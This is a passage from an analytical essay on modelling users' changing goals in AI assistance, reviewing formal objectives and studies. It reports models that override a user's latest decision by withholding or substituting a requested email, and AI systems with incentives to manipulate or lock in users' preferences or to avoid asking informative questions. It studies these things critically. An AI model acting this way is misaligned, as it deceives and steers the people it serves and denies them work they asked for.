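They also prove that a different robot avoids the trap. It occasionally tries every layout, though less often over time, and otherwise follows the user's most frequent request. If the user asks most often for whatever has worked best so far, the pair eventually uses the best layout almost all the time.

The people who learn best alone aren't always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one will, on their own, keep returning to inferior options. But each of their requests reveals whether the last attempt went well. If every result is either good or bad, the robot can use this information to do as well as the best possible strategy.

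The model fits Plott's hypothesis about practice, and it fits choices between things people can try, such as pillows. It fits conversations less well, because talking about a four-day week doesn't let anyone experience one. It also can't represent a person who comes to like a layout by living with it, because its payoffs are fixed. Chan and colleagues begin by observing that people's preferences "change with experience and time", but in their model only people's knowledge of the payoffs changes.

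### Goals that change on a fixed schedule

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the goal change. In each round the human has a new preference and acts on it. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, then responds, and both receive the same reward. The only restriction is that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so preferences can differ greatly from round to round, but not because of anything the assistant does.

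With this restriction, the paper gives efficient methods for the two players to learn to work together. It measures success by *regret*, the gap between what the players earn and what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. Players using these methods earn at least about 63% of what that best pair would have earned, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks towards zero.

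Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give an example of failure without the restriction. Suppose there are three possible preferences, but the human has only two signals. In any finished game, some pair of strategies would have got at least two-thirds of the rounds right by ignoring the rarest preference. But an opponent who has watched the players so far can always choose a next preference that they have at most an even chance of matching. The players then fall short of the full benchmark by an average of at least 1/6 per round (2/3 − 1/2), however long they play.

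This shows that a general guarantee of this kind requires users' preferences to be independent of what the assistant does. It doesn't show that assistants must do badly with impressionable people, because real users aren't trying to defeat their assistants. The benchmark also requires independence, because regret compares strategies on the sequence of preferences that actually occurred. If preferences respond to the assistant, another strategy would have led to different preferences.

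*HorizonBench* (2026) tests chat assistants with a similar kind of user. The user's preferences stay constant until a life event changes some of them, and the benchmark scores each reply by the preferences the user has at that point. It generates the sequence of preferences first and then the conversations from it, because a real conversation is usually consistent with several sequences. This is a sensible way to test whether an assistant notices that a user's preferences have changed, but the conversation can't cause the change, because the preferences are set before the conversation is generated.

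A scheduled goal, which sets a separate goal for each round, therefore keeps all three claims. It could represent the woman with the resignation letter as someone who wants a letter at ten and a four-day week at eleven, but only if she would have switched at eleven whatever the assistant said.

### Options that the user does not rank

Another possibility is that the user has several aims and no settled way of trading them off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, represent such a person with two or more hidden utilities in place of one. Here are some invented scores for the woman with the resignation letter:

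| | Health | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Four-day week | 8 | 4 |
| Transfer | 4 | 8 |
| Resigning | 6 | 0 |

She prefers a four-day week to resigning, since it is better on both counts. She has no ranking between a four-day week and a transfer.

If someone makes her choose between those two anyway, she has to weigh health against income on the spot, and the weights may differ from day to day. If health gets 60% of the weight, the four-day week scores 6.4 and the transfer 5.6. If health gets 40%, the scores are reversed. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility will take her changed choice as evidence that she makes mistakes.

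That conclusion matters in the assistance game, where the robot can act at once, let the human decide, or do nothing. A robot that is certain of someone's utility, and thinks they choose unreliably, has no reason to let them decide. Benavoli and colleagues show that this problem disappears if people can answer that two options are incomparable. Letting a rational person decide is then never worse than acting at once or doing nothing. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that training language models on forced choices between two responses is flawed.

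This repair keeps *independence* and a weaker form of *existence*, since a partial ranking exists beforehand. But *authority* covers fewer cases, because the partial ranking makes resigning a mistake without determining whether a four-day week or a transfer would be a success. In the paper's model, a person keeps the status quo if she finds a proposal no better. So if a transfer request is already on the screen when the assistant proposes a four-day week, she keeps the transfer, and in the opposite order she keeps the four-day week. Her choice therefore depends on the default, which the assistant may have set.

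Gaps in the ranking alone don't explain the experiments either. Weights that vary at random would not produce a difference as large as the one between choosing and matching in the traffic deaths problem. People would have to put more weight on lives, on average, when they choose than when they match. The hidden variable would then have to describe how a person's weights depend on the question.

### A disposition to form goals

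Fourati and colleagues write that target emergence is a property of how the person and the AI system interact, and not necessarily a hidden quantity to estimate. A defender of hidden goals can answer that how a person responds to an interaction is itself a hidden quantity. Let D be the user's whole disposition, a function that maps any history h to the goal D(h) the user would have after it. D returns a four-day week if the woman hears about shorter hours first, and a transfer if she hears about transfers first.

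D exists before the first message. The assistant's words affect which history occurs, but they don't change what D returns for any history. *Existence* and *independence* therefore hold again, and path dependence becomes another fact about the user for the assistant to learn. An assistant that knew D could predict the final goal for any history.

It still wouldn't know what to do, for the following reasons:

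1. Before the conversation, D settles which goal the user would have after each possible history.
2. The assistant's messages help to determine which history occurs.
3. A hidden variable defines success only if it ranks the results that the assistant could bring about.
4. When different histories lead to conflicting goals, D doesn't rank the results.
5. So in those cases D doesn't define success.

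Granting Premise 1 helps the defender a lot, because for some possible conversations there may be no fact about what the woman would want afterward. If what she would want depends partly on chance, D can return probabilities instead of a single goal, and the rest of the argument still works.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. An assistant that tries to stay neutral by asking an open question or keeping quiet still produces some history, and D returns a goal for that history too.

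Premise 3 just states what *authority* requires. CollabLLM can compute R*(t | g) because g is enough to score any conversation. A defender could drop this requirement and use D only for prediction, but then D would no longer provide a way to score conversations, which was the purpose of the hidden goal.

Most of the disagreement is likely to be about premise 4. Suppose the woman will get whatever she ends up asking for, and each of her two possible goals scores the outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented):

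| History | Resulting goal | Score for a four-day week | Score for a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours come up first | Four-day week | 9 | 5 |
| Transfers come up first | Transfer | 4 | 7 |

The assistant should mention shorter hours first under the goal in the top row, since 9 is more than 5, but transfers first under the goal in the bottom row, since 7 is more than 4. D contains both rows and nothing that gives either priority.

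The assistant could pick the history that leaves her most satisfied by her own eventual standard, which would be the four-day week, by 9 to 7. But this rule isn't part of D, and it requires the two goals to use the same scale. Doubling both numbers in the bottom row, to 8 and 14, wouldn't change any choice made by the woman who wants a transfer, but the rule would then favour the transfer by 14 to 9. Averaging the two goals has the same weakness. The average favours the four-day week by 6.5 to 6 with the original numbers, and the transfer by 9.5 to 8.5 after the doubling.

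A better reply is that the woman may also have views about the histories themselves. She might want to hear all the options before she discusses any of them, or object to an assistant that pushes its favourite. Such views could settle the matter, but they are facts about her beyond D. They may also depend on the history, which would raise the same question about them.

Calling D a goal also stretches the word's usual meaning. A glass is disposed to break when it falls, but breaking is not its goal. If an hour of flattery would make someone want to gamble away their savings, their D includes that fact, but that is no reason to flatter them.

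### Changing rewards in a decision process

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal version of this problem. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has states of the world, s, actions, a, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one reward function. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds a set of possible cognitive states for the person, Θ, and a separate reward function, R_θ, for each one. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs or moods. The world and the person change together:

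T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

T is the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, θ_{t+1}, given the current ones and the AI system's action, a_t. Since θ_{t+1} depends on a_t, the model no longer assumes *independence*.

A process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have. In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. He scores each action like this:

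| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he normally is | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Normal Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he has become a believer, while Bob the believer wants the system to always show it, so no policy is best for both.

Most readers will side with normal Bob. Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with the Diana who has exercised. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

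Carroll and colleagues admit that this argument depends partly on leaving out details. Someone could add that exercise is good for Diana and that the conspiracy theories are false. They answer that in practice nobody could collect every relevant detail. A stronger answer is that these details aren't facts about which goals follow which histories, so adding them means going beyond D.

Making θ part of the state of the world doesn't settle the objective by itself. We could write a combined state, (s, θ), and use one reward function for all combined states. But Bob's cognitive state can change during a single step, so we still have to choose which of his cognitive states to use in evaluating that step. The obvious choice is his state at the start of the step. That amounts to adopting what the paper calls the real-time objective, under which each moment counts as the person rates it at the time.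 With the numbers above, an assistant following this objective would turn Bob into a believer in any interaction of three or more steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 10 + 10 + 10.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward. The rewritten state includes everything that has happened so far, and the whole reward arrives at the end. This explains why a richer hidden variable can look like a solution. Defenders of the fixed-goal model can always represent success with one unchanging function, but that function includes the scoring rule, which had to come from somewhere other than the user's disposition.

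*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also makes preferences part of the changing system. It separates the AI system's actions, which its learned policy determines, from the *interaction structure*, which designers and institutions determine. The interaction structure is how the AI system presents information, frames options and asks for input. This distinction is useful because it shows that designers and institutions decide whether shorter hours or transfers come up first, though they still need a standard for deciding.

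### When asking decides the answer

A related problem arises when a machine learns its goal while it is acting. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as a function that takes a complete history and returns probabilities for different reward functions. This function has the same form as D.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the machine's actions can reveal but not change. It is *unriggable* if the machine's actions cannot change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

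The paper's example is a child who is choosing between two careers, banker and doctor, and will accept the answer of whichever parent they ask. Becoming a banker is easier to do well at, so it earns 10 points if banker is the answer, while becoming a doctor earns 1 point if doctor is the answer. The type of learning process depends on what the parents would say:

| Parents' answers | Type of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
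|---|---|---|
| They agree, with either career equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since both parents would reveal the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of each career is always 1/2, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

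The fixed-goal model assumes that users are like the parents who agree. But the bet that players in the Las Vegas casino favoured often depended on whether they were choosing between bets or pricing them, which makes them more like the parents who disagree.

Riggable learning can make a machine act against every goal it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point, whichever career the child ends up with. Asking the father then scores higher by both standards, 10 to 9 by the banker standard and 1 to 0 by the doctor standard. But a child who wants the highest score by whichever standard they end up with will ask the mother, because asking her leads to a score of 9 as a banker, while asking the father leads to a score of 1 as a doctor.

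In a small simulated world, Armstrong and colleagues found that a machine may also avoid asking. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the machine avoided them, left the choice of career unsettled and pursued the banker's money. An assistant with the same incentive might avoid a question because the answer would probably make its task harder.

They offer a remedy that works for any learning process. The designers pick a default course of action, and the machine pursues the goal it would have learned by following that default, so its real actions can no longer affect the goal. In the simulation, the default was to go to the mother, so the right career was by definition the one she would name.

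The designers might define the goal of the woman with the resignation letter as whatever she would have wanted after reading an alphabetical list of all the options. This would stop the assistant from steering her towards an easier goal. It restores *independence* and *authority*, but only because the designers have chosen one history over the rest. In the child's case, if they had chosen the history with the father as the default, the correct career would have been doctor.

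Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers have to settle a great deal in advance. This is a practical drawback, because much of the value of a conversation is that users can correct the assistant as they go.

### Where the plain model is good enough

None of this matters much if the goals a user might form all favour the same result. Carroll and colleagues point out that a process with only one reward function is never normatively ambiguous. The same is true of a process with several reward functions if one policy is best under all of them. The programmer with the faulty list function and the traveller to Leeds are in this position. In these tasks something outside the conversation, such as a failing test or an appointment, keeps the goal fixed, so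 developers can safely use the plain model.

The plain model also does little harm when the goals differ but the difference is minor. Few people would mind if the order of two suggestions decided whether their spreadsheet had blue or green headings. Developers can also apply the model to only part of a task. For example, a benchmark could penalize an assistant for offering a wool sweater to a shopper with a wool allergy, but leave the choice of colour unscored.

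Assuming a fixed goal is usually safer for a short conversation than for a long relationship. Mitchell and colleagues write that a single session often has one definite goal, but that people's higher-level goals can change significantly over months. Their example of such a session is someone seeking advice, which is a doubtful choice because people often ask for advice when they haven't decided what they want.

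*UPSHIFT* (2026) allows that a user's goals may change, but nevertheless looks for something stable across many sessions. It treats a user's follow-up messages as attempts to get a response they will like better, and hypothesizes that combining many of these messages leaves a component that also predicts what the user will like in future tasks. This is plausible for length and tone, for example. But the replies a user has read can shape even a stable taste. Someone who has read a thousand replies full of bullet points may have come to like bullet points because of them.

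The same person can also move from one kind of task to the other. Once the woman has agreed on a four-day week with her manager, she might ask the assistant to correct the start date in the confirmation email. There is then one right date, and she had it in mind before she asked.

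## Serving the goal the user began with

One view is that an assistant succeeds if it satisfies the user's initial goal, whatever the user comes to want later. On this view, the woman who asked for a resignation letter should get one, even though she later became interested in a four-day week.

Carroll and colleagues call the formal version the *initial-reward objective*:

maximise E[ Σ_t R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

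R_θ scores each step as a person in cognitive state θ would. This objective always uses θ_0, the user's state at the start, so later states don't affect the score. Unlike the fixed-goal model, it allows for changes in the user's goals, including changes the assistant causes. It keeps *authority*, but only for the initial goal.

Developers can end up with this objective without choosing it. They might learn what a user wants, store the result as a reward function, and use it to train an assistant over long simulated conversations. A test can build in a similar priority. A scoring rubric in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gives the judge a user's long-term goal and a conflicting immediate preference. An assistant loses points for supporting the preference, or for a "major shift from Round 0", its first response.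 That is reasonable for a student who wants to pass an exam but would rather watch television, though calling one of the two wants the "goal" decides in advance that it should take priority.

The three main arguments for serving the user's initial goal are that it formed before the assistant could influence it, that people sometimes want their earlier decisions to bind them, and that an assistant that gets no credit for satisfying new goals seems to have no reason to create them.

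### Before the assistant had any influence

The woman asked for a letter before the assistant had replied, so the assistant can't have given her the idea. She began to want a four-day week after the assistant mentioned shorter hours. To anyone worried about manipulation, the earlier goal looks safer to serve.

However, the goal she began with is free only of this assistant's influence in this conversation. A colleague who had just resigned, or a chat with the same assistant the week before, may have influenced her first message.

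A goal that the assistant did not influence can also be a bad one to serve. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a user, Charlie, initially wants and then train the chatbot to give him that. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them himself.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a related difficulty about people whose moral judgements change over time. Developers might want to ignore some of these changes, but if people were constructing their preferences as they went, the later decisions may be the ones that reflect "well-formed preferences". The paper concludes that developers need to understand why the judgements changed. The order of the judgements doesn't settle which ones developers should follow.

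### Binding a later self

Carroll and colleagues' opening example makes a stronger case for the initial goal. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant has a particular reason to honor her earlier request, because she foresaw the later one and said what to do about it.

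People also limit their own later choices without AI, for example by keeping junk food out of the house or leaving their credit cards behind when they go to a casino. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) uses these examples to distinguish two kinds of people who understand their own situation. Those who expect temptation value ways to bind themselves, while those who face uncertainty prefer to stay flexible.

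Alice expects temptation, whereas someone whose goal is still forming doesn't yet know what she would be binding herself to. The self-binding argument therefore supports serving the initial goal in cases like Alice's but counts against it in many conversations where goals form. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about economists' work on self-control, which mostly deals with cases, such as smoking, where the better course is already clear.

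Even a firm desire may apply only for as long as the person has it. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) calls such desires conditional on their own persistence. For example, I may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if I still feel like it then. Other desires have no such condition. Someone who spends fifty years trying to save Venice may want the city to survive even if they later stop caring about it.

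A request for a resignation letter is probably closer to the moonlight swim. The woman wants to send the letter only if she still wants to leave when it is ready, as most people would. If she changed her mind, an assistant that insisted on the letter would be misreading her initial goal. The initial-reward formula has no obvious place for this condition, because R_{θ_0} scores what happens in the world, not what she wants by then. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about changes in preferences.

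Parfit also considers desires that rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. He finds it plausible that people who lose such a desire because they have changed their minds can rationally ignore it, unless they regard the change as a corruption. This helps with Alice. If her doctor has told her that the diet was unnecessary, she has changed her mind and the old instruction no longer serves a purpose. If she is hungry and walking past a burger restaurant, she probably thinks much as she did before, and she gave the instruction for situations like this.

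### An assistant with no reason to change minds

Suppose developers had trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, and she might end up happy with her fast food. Under the initial-reward objective, the assistant would gain nothing by this, because the objective would still score the result by Alice's original wish to be healthy.

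The argument is right about that incentive but omits others. People who change their minds also act differently, which can lower the score by their original standard. The assistant then has an incentive to prevent that change. Carroll and colleagues call the result *reward lock-in*, in which an AI system keeps a person unnaturally attached to one reward function.

They illustrate it with a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot make onion soup together. The person cares about the team's score and, at first, enjoys delivering finished soups but not handling onions. Each task becomes more enjoyable with practice, so putting one onion in a pot moves the person halfway towards preferring that task. Under the person's initial preferences, only deliveries earn a bonus, so the robot has a reason to block the person from the onions, even when adding one would raise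 the team's score.

Blocking someone's path looks less like manipulation than persuasion does, but it is still influence, because the person would have changed if the robot had stayed out of the way. Bob's case is worse. An assistant that serves the goal he began with should keep him believing conspiracy theories if he starts out that way, and win him back if he recovers by chance. Periodically asking people what they want may not help, because someone in Bob's position may ask for more of the same.

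Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a slower form of lock-in across a population. Each user has a personal assistant with a model of the user's values. Using the assistant pulls the user's values towards that model, while experience pulls them towards whatever values fit current conditions.

A simplified version of their equations, with invented numbers, shows the effect. A user's value starts at 0, but conditions have changed so that 1 would fit best. At each step, experience moves the value 10% of the way to 1, and the assistant moves it 10% of the way back to its model of the user. If the model stays at 0, the value settles at 0.5. If the assistant instead moves the value 30% of the way back at each step, it settles at 0.25. If the model keeps updating to match the user, both eventually reach 1.

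Tomašev and colleagues therefore conclude that assistants that adapt to users carry less risk of lock-in than ones that stay anchored to the past. The model assumes that both the pull and a best-fitting set of values exist, so it shows what would happen if assistants had this effect but gives no evidence that they do.

An assistant can also change someone's goal while serving it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man, Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing that ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

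By Derek's initial standard, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. He would then rate every further step at −10, but the objective would ignore those ratings. The assistant gains nothing from his change of heart, but it has a reason to take the actions that cause it. An assistant scored on the initial goal can therefore still have a reason to act in ways that change what people want.

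If Derek accepted the unhappiness in advance, the assistant may be right to encourage him. But that would be because Derek has authority over his later self, which doesn't support the claim about incentives.

Parfit's own case is milder. From the age of 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, whatever he might want later. He then lost that desire, though no helper caused the change and he never came to think less of poetry. He asks whether his past desire still gives him a reason to write poems.

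In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the assistant serves the user's original goal by changing it. A man aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This meets his original goal exactly, for a score of 0, but by his new standard the same two units score −5, because he is anxious and short of his target. Carroll and colleagues admit that this example is implausible, but people use a harmless version of the same trick on themselves when they set a clock five minutes fast.

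### Assistants that hold on to an earlier plan

Some assistants already favour a user's earlier direction over the latest one. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested six models on a conversation in which a founder spends ten turns working through concerns about taking a company public. The founder then decides that the company should stay private and asks for an email telling the board. The models carried out this decision cleanly in only 9 of 90 responses. They withheld the email in 45, and in the other 36 they wrote one that only paused or delayed the plan to go public.

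The models may have been guarding against a hasty decision rather than protecting the original plan. A second scenario, about whether to rehire a dismissed employee, suggests that the earlier conversation itself matters. With no earlier conversation, five of the models wrote all 130 requested messages. After conversations that favored the opposite decision, the six models wrote 197 of 270.

Yang then studied the effect on people. In a role-playing experiment, 360 participants wrote a letter supporting a start-up investment, learned that the lead investor had pulled out most of its money, and decided to withdraw completely. They asked an assistant, whose replies Yang had written in advance, for a cancellation letter. The results for four of the six groups were:

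| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier reasons | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

Participants who received the substituted letter were no more likely than those who received the cancellation to feel that the assistant was trying to change their minds. Of the 45 who sent the substituted letter, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel, and the other 34 said they now wanted a suspension.

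Yang's results are evidence that keeping to a user's earlier goal can change what the user wants. By the end, 70% of the people given the substituted letter said they preferred suspension, compared with 43% of those whose assistant had complied. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so the letter probably caused the difference, although Yang can't tell whether people changed their minds before or after sending it.

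The 43% also matters because it shows that many people moved back towards their earlier plan without any resistance from the assistant, so the latest instruction was not always a settled decision either. The company and the money were fictional, which may have made it easier to waver. The experiment also doesn't test the initial-reward objective directly, since the assistant had helped participants to write the case for investing before they changed their plan. It does show the harm in favouring an earlier plan without telling the user.

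### Openings that settle too little

When users form their goals during a conversation, the goal they began with may be too vague to serve. A user who asks for a poem with an animal in it may have no preference yet between cats and dogs. An assistant that follows the request faithfully still has to make most of the choices, and those choices may shape what the user comes to like.

Users sometimes write a first request only to get started. One mathematician, for example, gave AlphaEvolve a deliberately rough first description, and holding the mathematician to it would have defeated the purpose of writing it.

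Read narrowly, the woman's initial goal in the resignation letter example is to have a letter and leave. The assistant should then write the letter without mentioning shorter hours, because that might lead her to stay. Asking for her reasons carries the same risk. The assistant also may not need to warn her that she would lose a bonus by leaving before March, because a standard based on her initial cognitive state can include her mistaken beliefs. It would be sensible to score the result by what she would want if she knew about the bonus, but that would no longer be the goal she began with.

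On the broad reading, she wants to stop being exhausted by the end of every week, so the assistant's remark about shorter hours is helpful, which seems right. But several plans could satisfy that goal, and the assistant can't use it to choose between them. Defenders of the initial goal can define it narrowly enough to guide the assistant or broadly enough to make the remark helpful, but in this case it is hard to do both.

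### The goal the user would have reached alone

The closest repair allows for change but removes the assistant's part in it. People's goals develop without AI, so the assistant could serve the goals that the user would have had at each point if it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this the *natural-shifts objective*:

maximise E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | no action by the assistant) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

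For each step, the formula takes every state the person might have been in without the assistant and weights that state's score by its probability. Charlie's chatbot would no longer be tied to his first thoughts if he would have come to question them without its help.

Suppose there was a 60% chance that the woman would still have wanted to resign and a 40% chance that she would have thought of a four-day week herself. Someone who wants to resign gives the letter 10 points and a four-day week 2. Someone who wants a four-day week gives that option 10 and the letter 0. The letter then scores 6 (0.6 × 10) and the four-day week 5.2 (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10), so the assistant should favour the letter. If the chances were even, the four-day week would score 6 and the letter 5. Nobody could estimate the probabilities precisely enough to rely on either answer, and the calculation leaves out what she actually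 wants by the end of the hour.

"Without the assistant" is also ambiguous. She might have copied a template, asked her sister or used a different chatbot, and each could have left her with a different goal. The repair was supposed to remove path dependence, but its result still depends on which alternative is chosen for comparison. Researchers who study how social media feeds influence people have the same difficulty. According to Carroll and colleagues, they have compared feeds with posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, other recommender systems and no platform at all.

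The repair doesn't help Derek either. He would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so under this objective the assistant should still push him into the life he will hate. The objective also excludes help that improves on what people would have worked out by themselves. If the woman would never have learned that people in her position can ask for shorter hours, her reasons for wanting them don't count.

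The repair is least useful when the user would have formed no goal. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher and would stay stuck without an AI system's encouragement. While stuck, Taylor would welcome a push towards either career and considers staying stuck the worst result. The natural-shifts objective therefore allows either push, so the assistant has to pick Taylor's career.

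Unlike Taylor, someone who asks for help finding an essay topic may have no ranking. Without the assistant, they might have spent the evening looking at a blank page, with no view about any topic. If their R_θ gives every topic the same score, any suggestion is as good as any other. If it gives no scores, the formula gives no result. Doing nothing would preserve the natural outcome, but the person came to the assistant to avoid that outcome.

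### When an early statement should count for more

An early statement deserves extra weight when the user meant it to govern later requests. Yang reports that a programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class (a self-contained unit of code), the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Unlike the founder, this programmer had given the assistant permission to hold to the earlier decision.

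Alice's instruction has the same feature. Both users anticipated a particular kind of request and said how to handle it, which is good evidence that they wanted the instruction followed even if they later stopped wanting it. Such an instruction carries less weight if the later request is of a different kind, or if the user has learned something that removes the reason for the instruction. An assistant often can't tell a change of mind from a lapse, so it may need to remind the user of the instruction and ask whether it still applies.

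Asking has a drawback, since participants whose assistant gave its view first were much less likely to send the letter they had requested. Yang suggests pausing to ask only when the stakes are high enough. Leaving a job would qualify, but the woman's opening message didn't say what the assistant should do if she changed her mind. If she had written that she talks herself out of leaving every spring and wants help going through with it this time, the assistant should have reminded her of that before helping her ask for a four-day week.

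## Serving the goal the user ends with

By the end of the hour, the woman with the resignation letter wants an email asking her manager for a four-day week. Most people would expect the assistant to write that email. On this view, an assistant succeeds if it satisfies the final goal, whatever the user asked for at the start.

Carroll and colleagues call the formal version the *final-reward objective*:

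maximise E[ Σ_t R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

H is the number of steps, and θ_H is the user's cognitive state after the last one. The formula scores every step by the standards the user has at the end, even steps taken before the user had them. The real-time objective instead scores each step by θ_t, the user's state at that step. Suppose the woman finds the assistant's question about her reasons intrusive at first but is glad of it by the end. The real-time objective would score the question by her initial irritation, whereas the formula would use only her later approval.

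Both objectives give up *independence*, since the assistant's actions can change the state used for scoring. Final scoring also requires the user to have a goal only at the end, so it can handle someone who arrives with no view about any essay topic and leaves with one, where the initial goal gave the assistant no guidance.

### Why the later goal might count for more

People usually know more at the end of a conversation than at the beginning. The woman has learned that people in her position sometimes ask for shorter hours, and perhaps that she would lose a bonus by leaving before March. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which such hindsight improves the result. A recommender can show users ordinary news or clickbait, which they rate highly at first but later find disillusioning. Clickbait is always the better choice by users' initial standards, because it hasn't disappointed them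 yet, but the recommender should stick to news if it is scored by their final standards.

The final goal is also what the user is now asking for. An assistant that delivered the letter instead would be claiming to know what the woman wants better than she does, based on something she said an hour ago. Overriding her looks paternalistic because she hasn't given the assistant permission to do so, unlike Alice, who asked hers to refuse her later requests for fast food.

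These arguments support doing what she asks at the end, but they give less support to planning for her final goal from the first message, as the formula requires. Under final scoring, Diana's AI trainer should nudge her to exercise when she is tired and doesn't want to be nudged, because she will approve once she has exercised. Carroll and colleagues point out that this risks being paternalistic too, since she may have good reason to want some peace.

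### Ratings that come after the reply

Developers usually train chat assistants on raters' choices between two finished replies, a method Carroll and colleagues liken to the final-reward objective. By the time raters choose, they have read both replies, and either one may have changed their idea of a good answer. A reply therefore gets credit for the impression it leaves, whether through a sound argument, flattery, a confident tone or a convenient omission.

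The comparison depends on two generous assumptions, that each word counts as a separate step and that raters start each reply in the same frame of mind, unaffected by the previous one. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of a changing preference. If a step is a whole reply, the same training looks more like a *myopic* objective, which scores only the next step. The raters are also often not the users, so the training rewards an assistant for winning over raters, and the same tactics may or may not work on users.

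Training on the ratings users give their own conversations at the end would more closely match the objective of serving the goal they end with, while training on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every message would be closer to the real-time objective.

### Changing the person who gives the score

The main objection to final scoring is that an assistant can do well by changing the user's standards instead of meeting them. Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a believer in conspiracy theories, shows how much difference this makes. If the system does the same thing at every step, his scores add up to these totals:

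| Number of steps | Real-time scoring: do nothing | Real-time scoring: show conspiracy theories | Final scoring: do nothing | Final scoring: show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time scoring, only the first act of influence loses 100 points, because Bob has not yet changed when it happens. Each later act gains 100, so converting him scores higher from three steps onwards. Its lead grows by 90 points with every further step.

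Final scoring doesn't count normal Bob's initial objection to the conspiracy theories. Even in a single step, the theories have made Bob a believer by the time he scores them, and he gives them 100.

A defender of real-time scoring could say that the −100 must be too small, since a Bob who truly dreaded becoming a believer would choose a number large enough to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believer could then raise his own numbers for the same reason, and the two Bobs could keep raising them forever. A larger number also wouldn't help under final scoring, which ignores what Bob thought before he changed.

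A scoring rule can favour influence even when the person would rather not be influenced, both before and after it happens. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person gives the AI system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. Once influenced, they score more generously, giving 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for influence. Real-time scoring favours influence over two steps, because influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 points, while doing nothing twice earns 5 + 5. Final scoring favours influence in one step, by 20 points to 5.

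An assistant may also steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In the *Overcooked* kitchen, each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who likes handling onions has more chances to enjoy the work. Either objective gives the robot a reason to block the plates until someone who prefers delivering soups gives up and gets used to onions.

None of this is a reason to refuse the woman her email. The problem arises when developers train an assistant to maximise users' final satisfaction, because that training rewards anything that makes users easier to satisfy.

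### Planning less far ahead, or further

Developers might try to remove the incentive by changing the assistant's *planning horizon*, the number of steps over which it adds up the score. With real-time scoring and a horizon of two, for example, the assistant would leave Bob alone.

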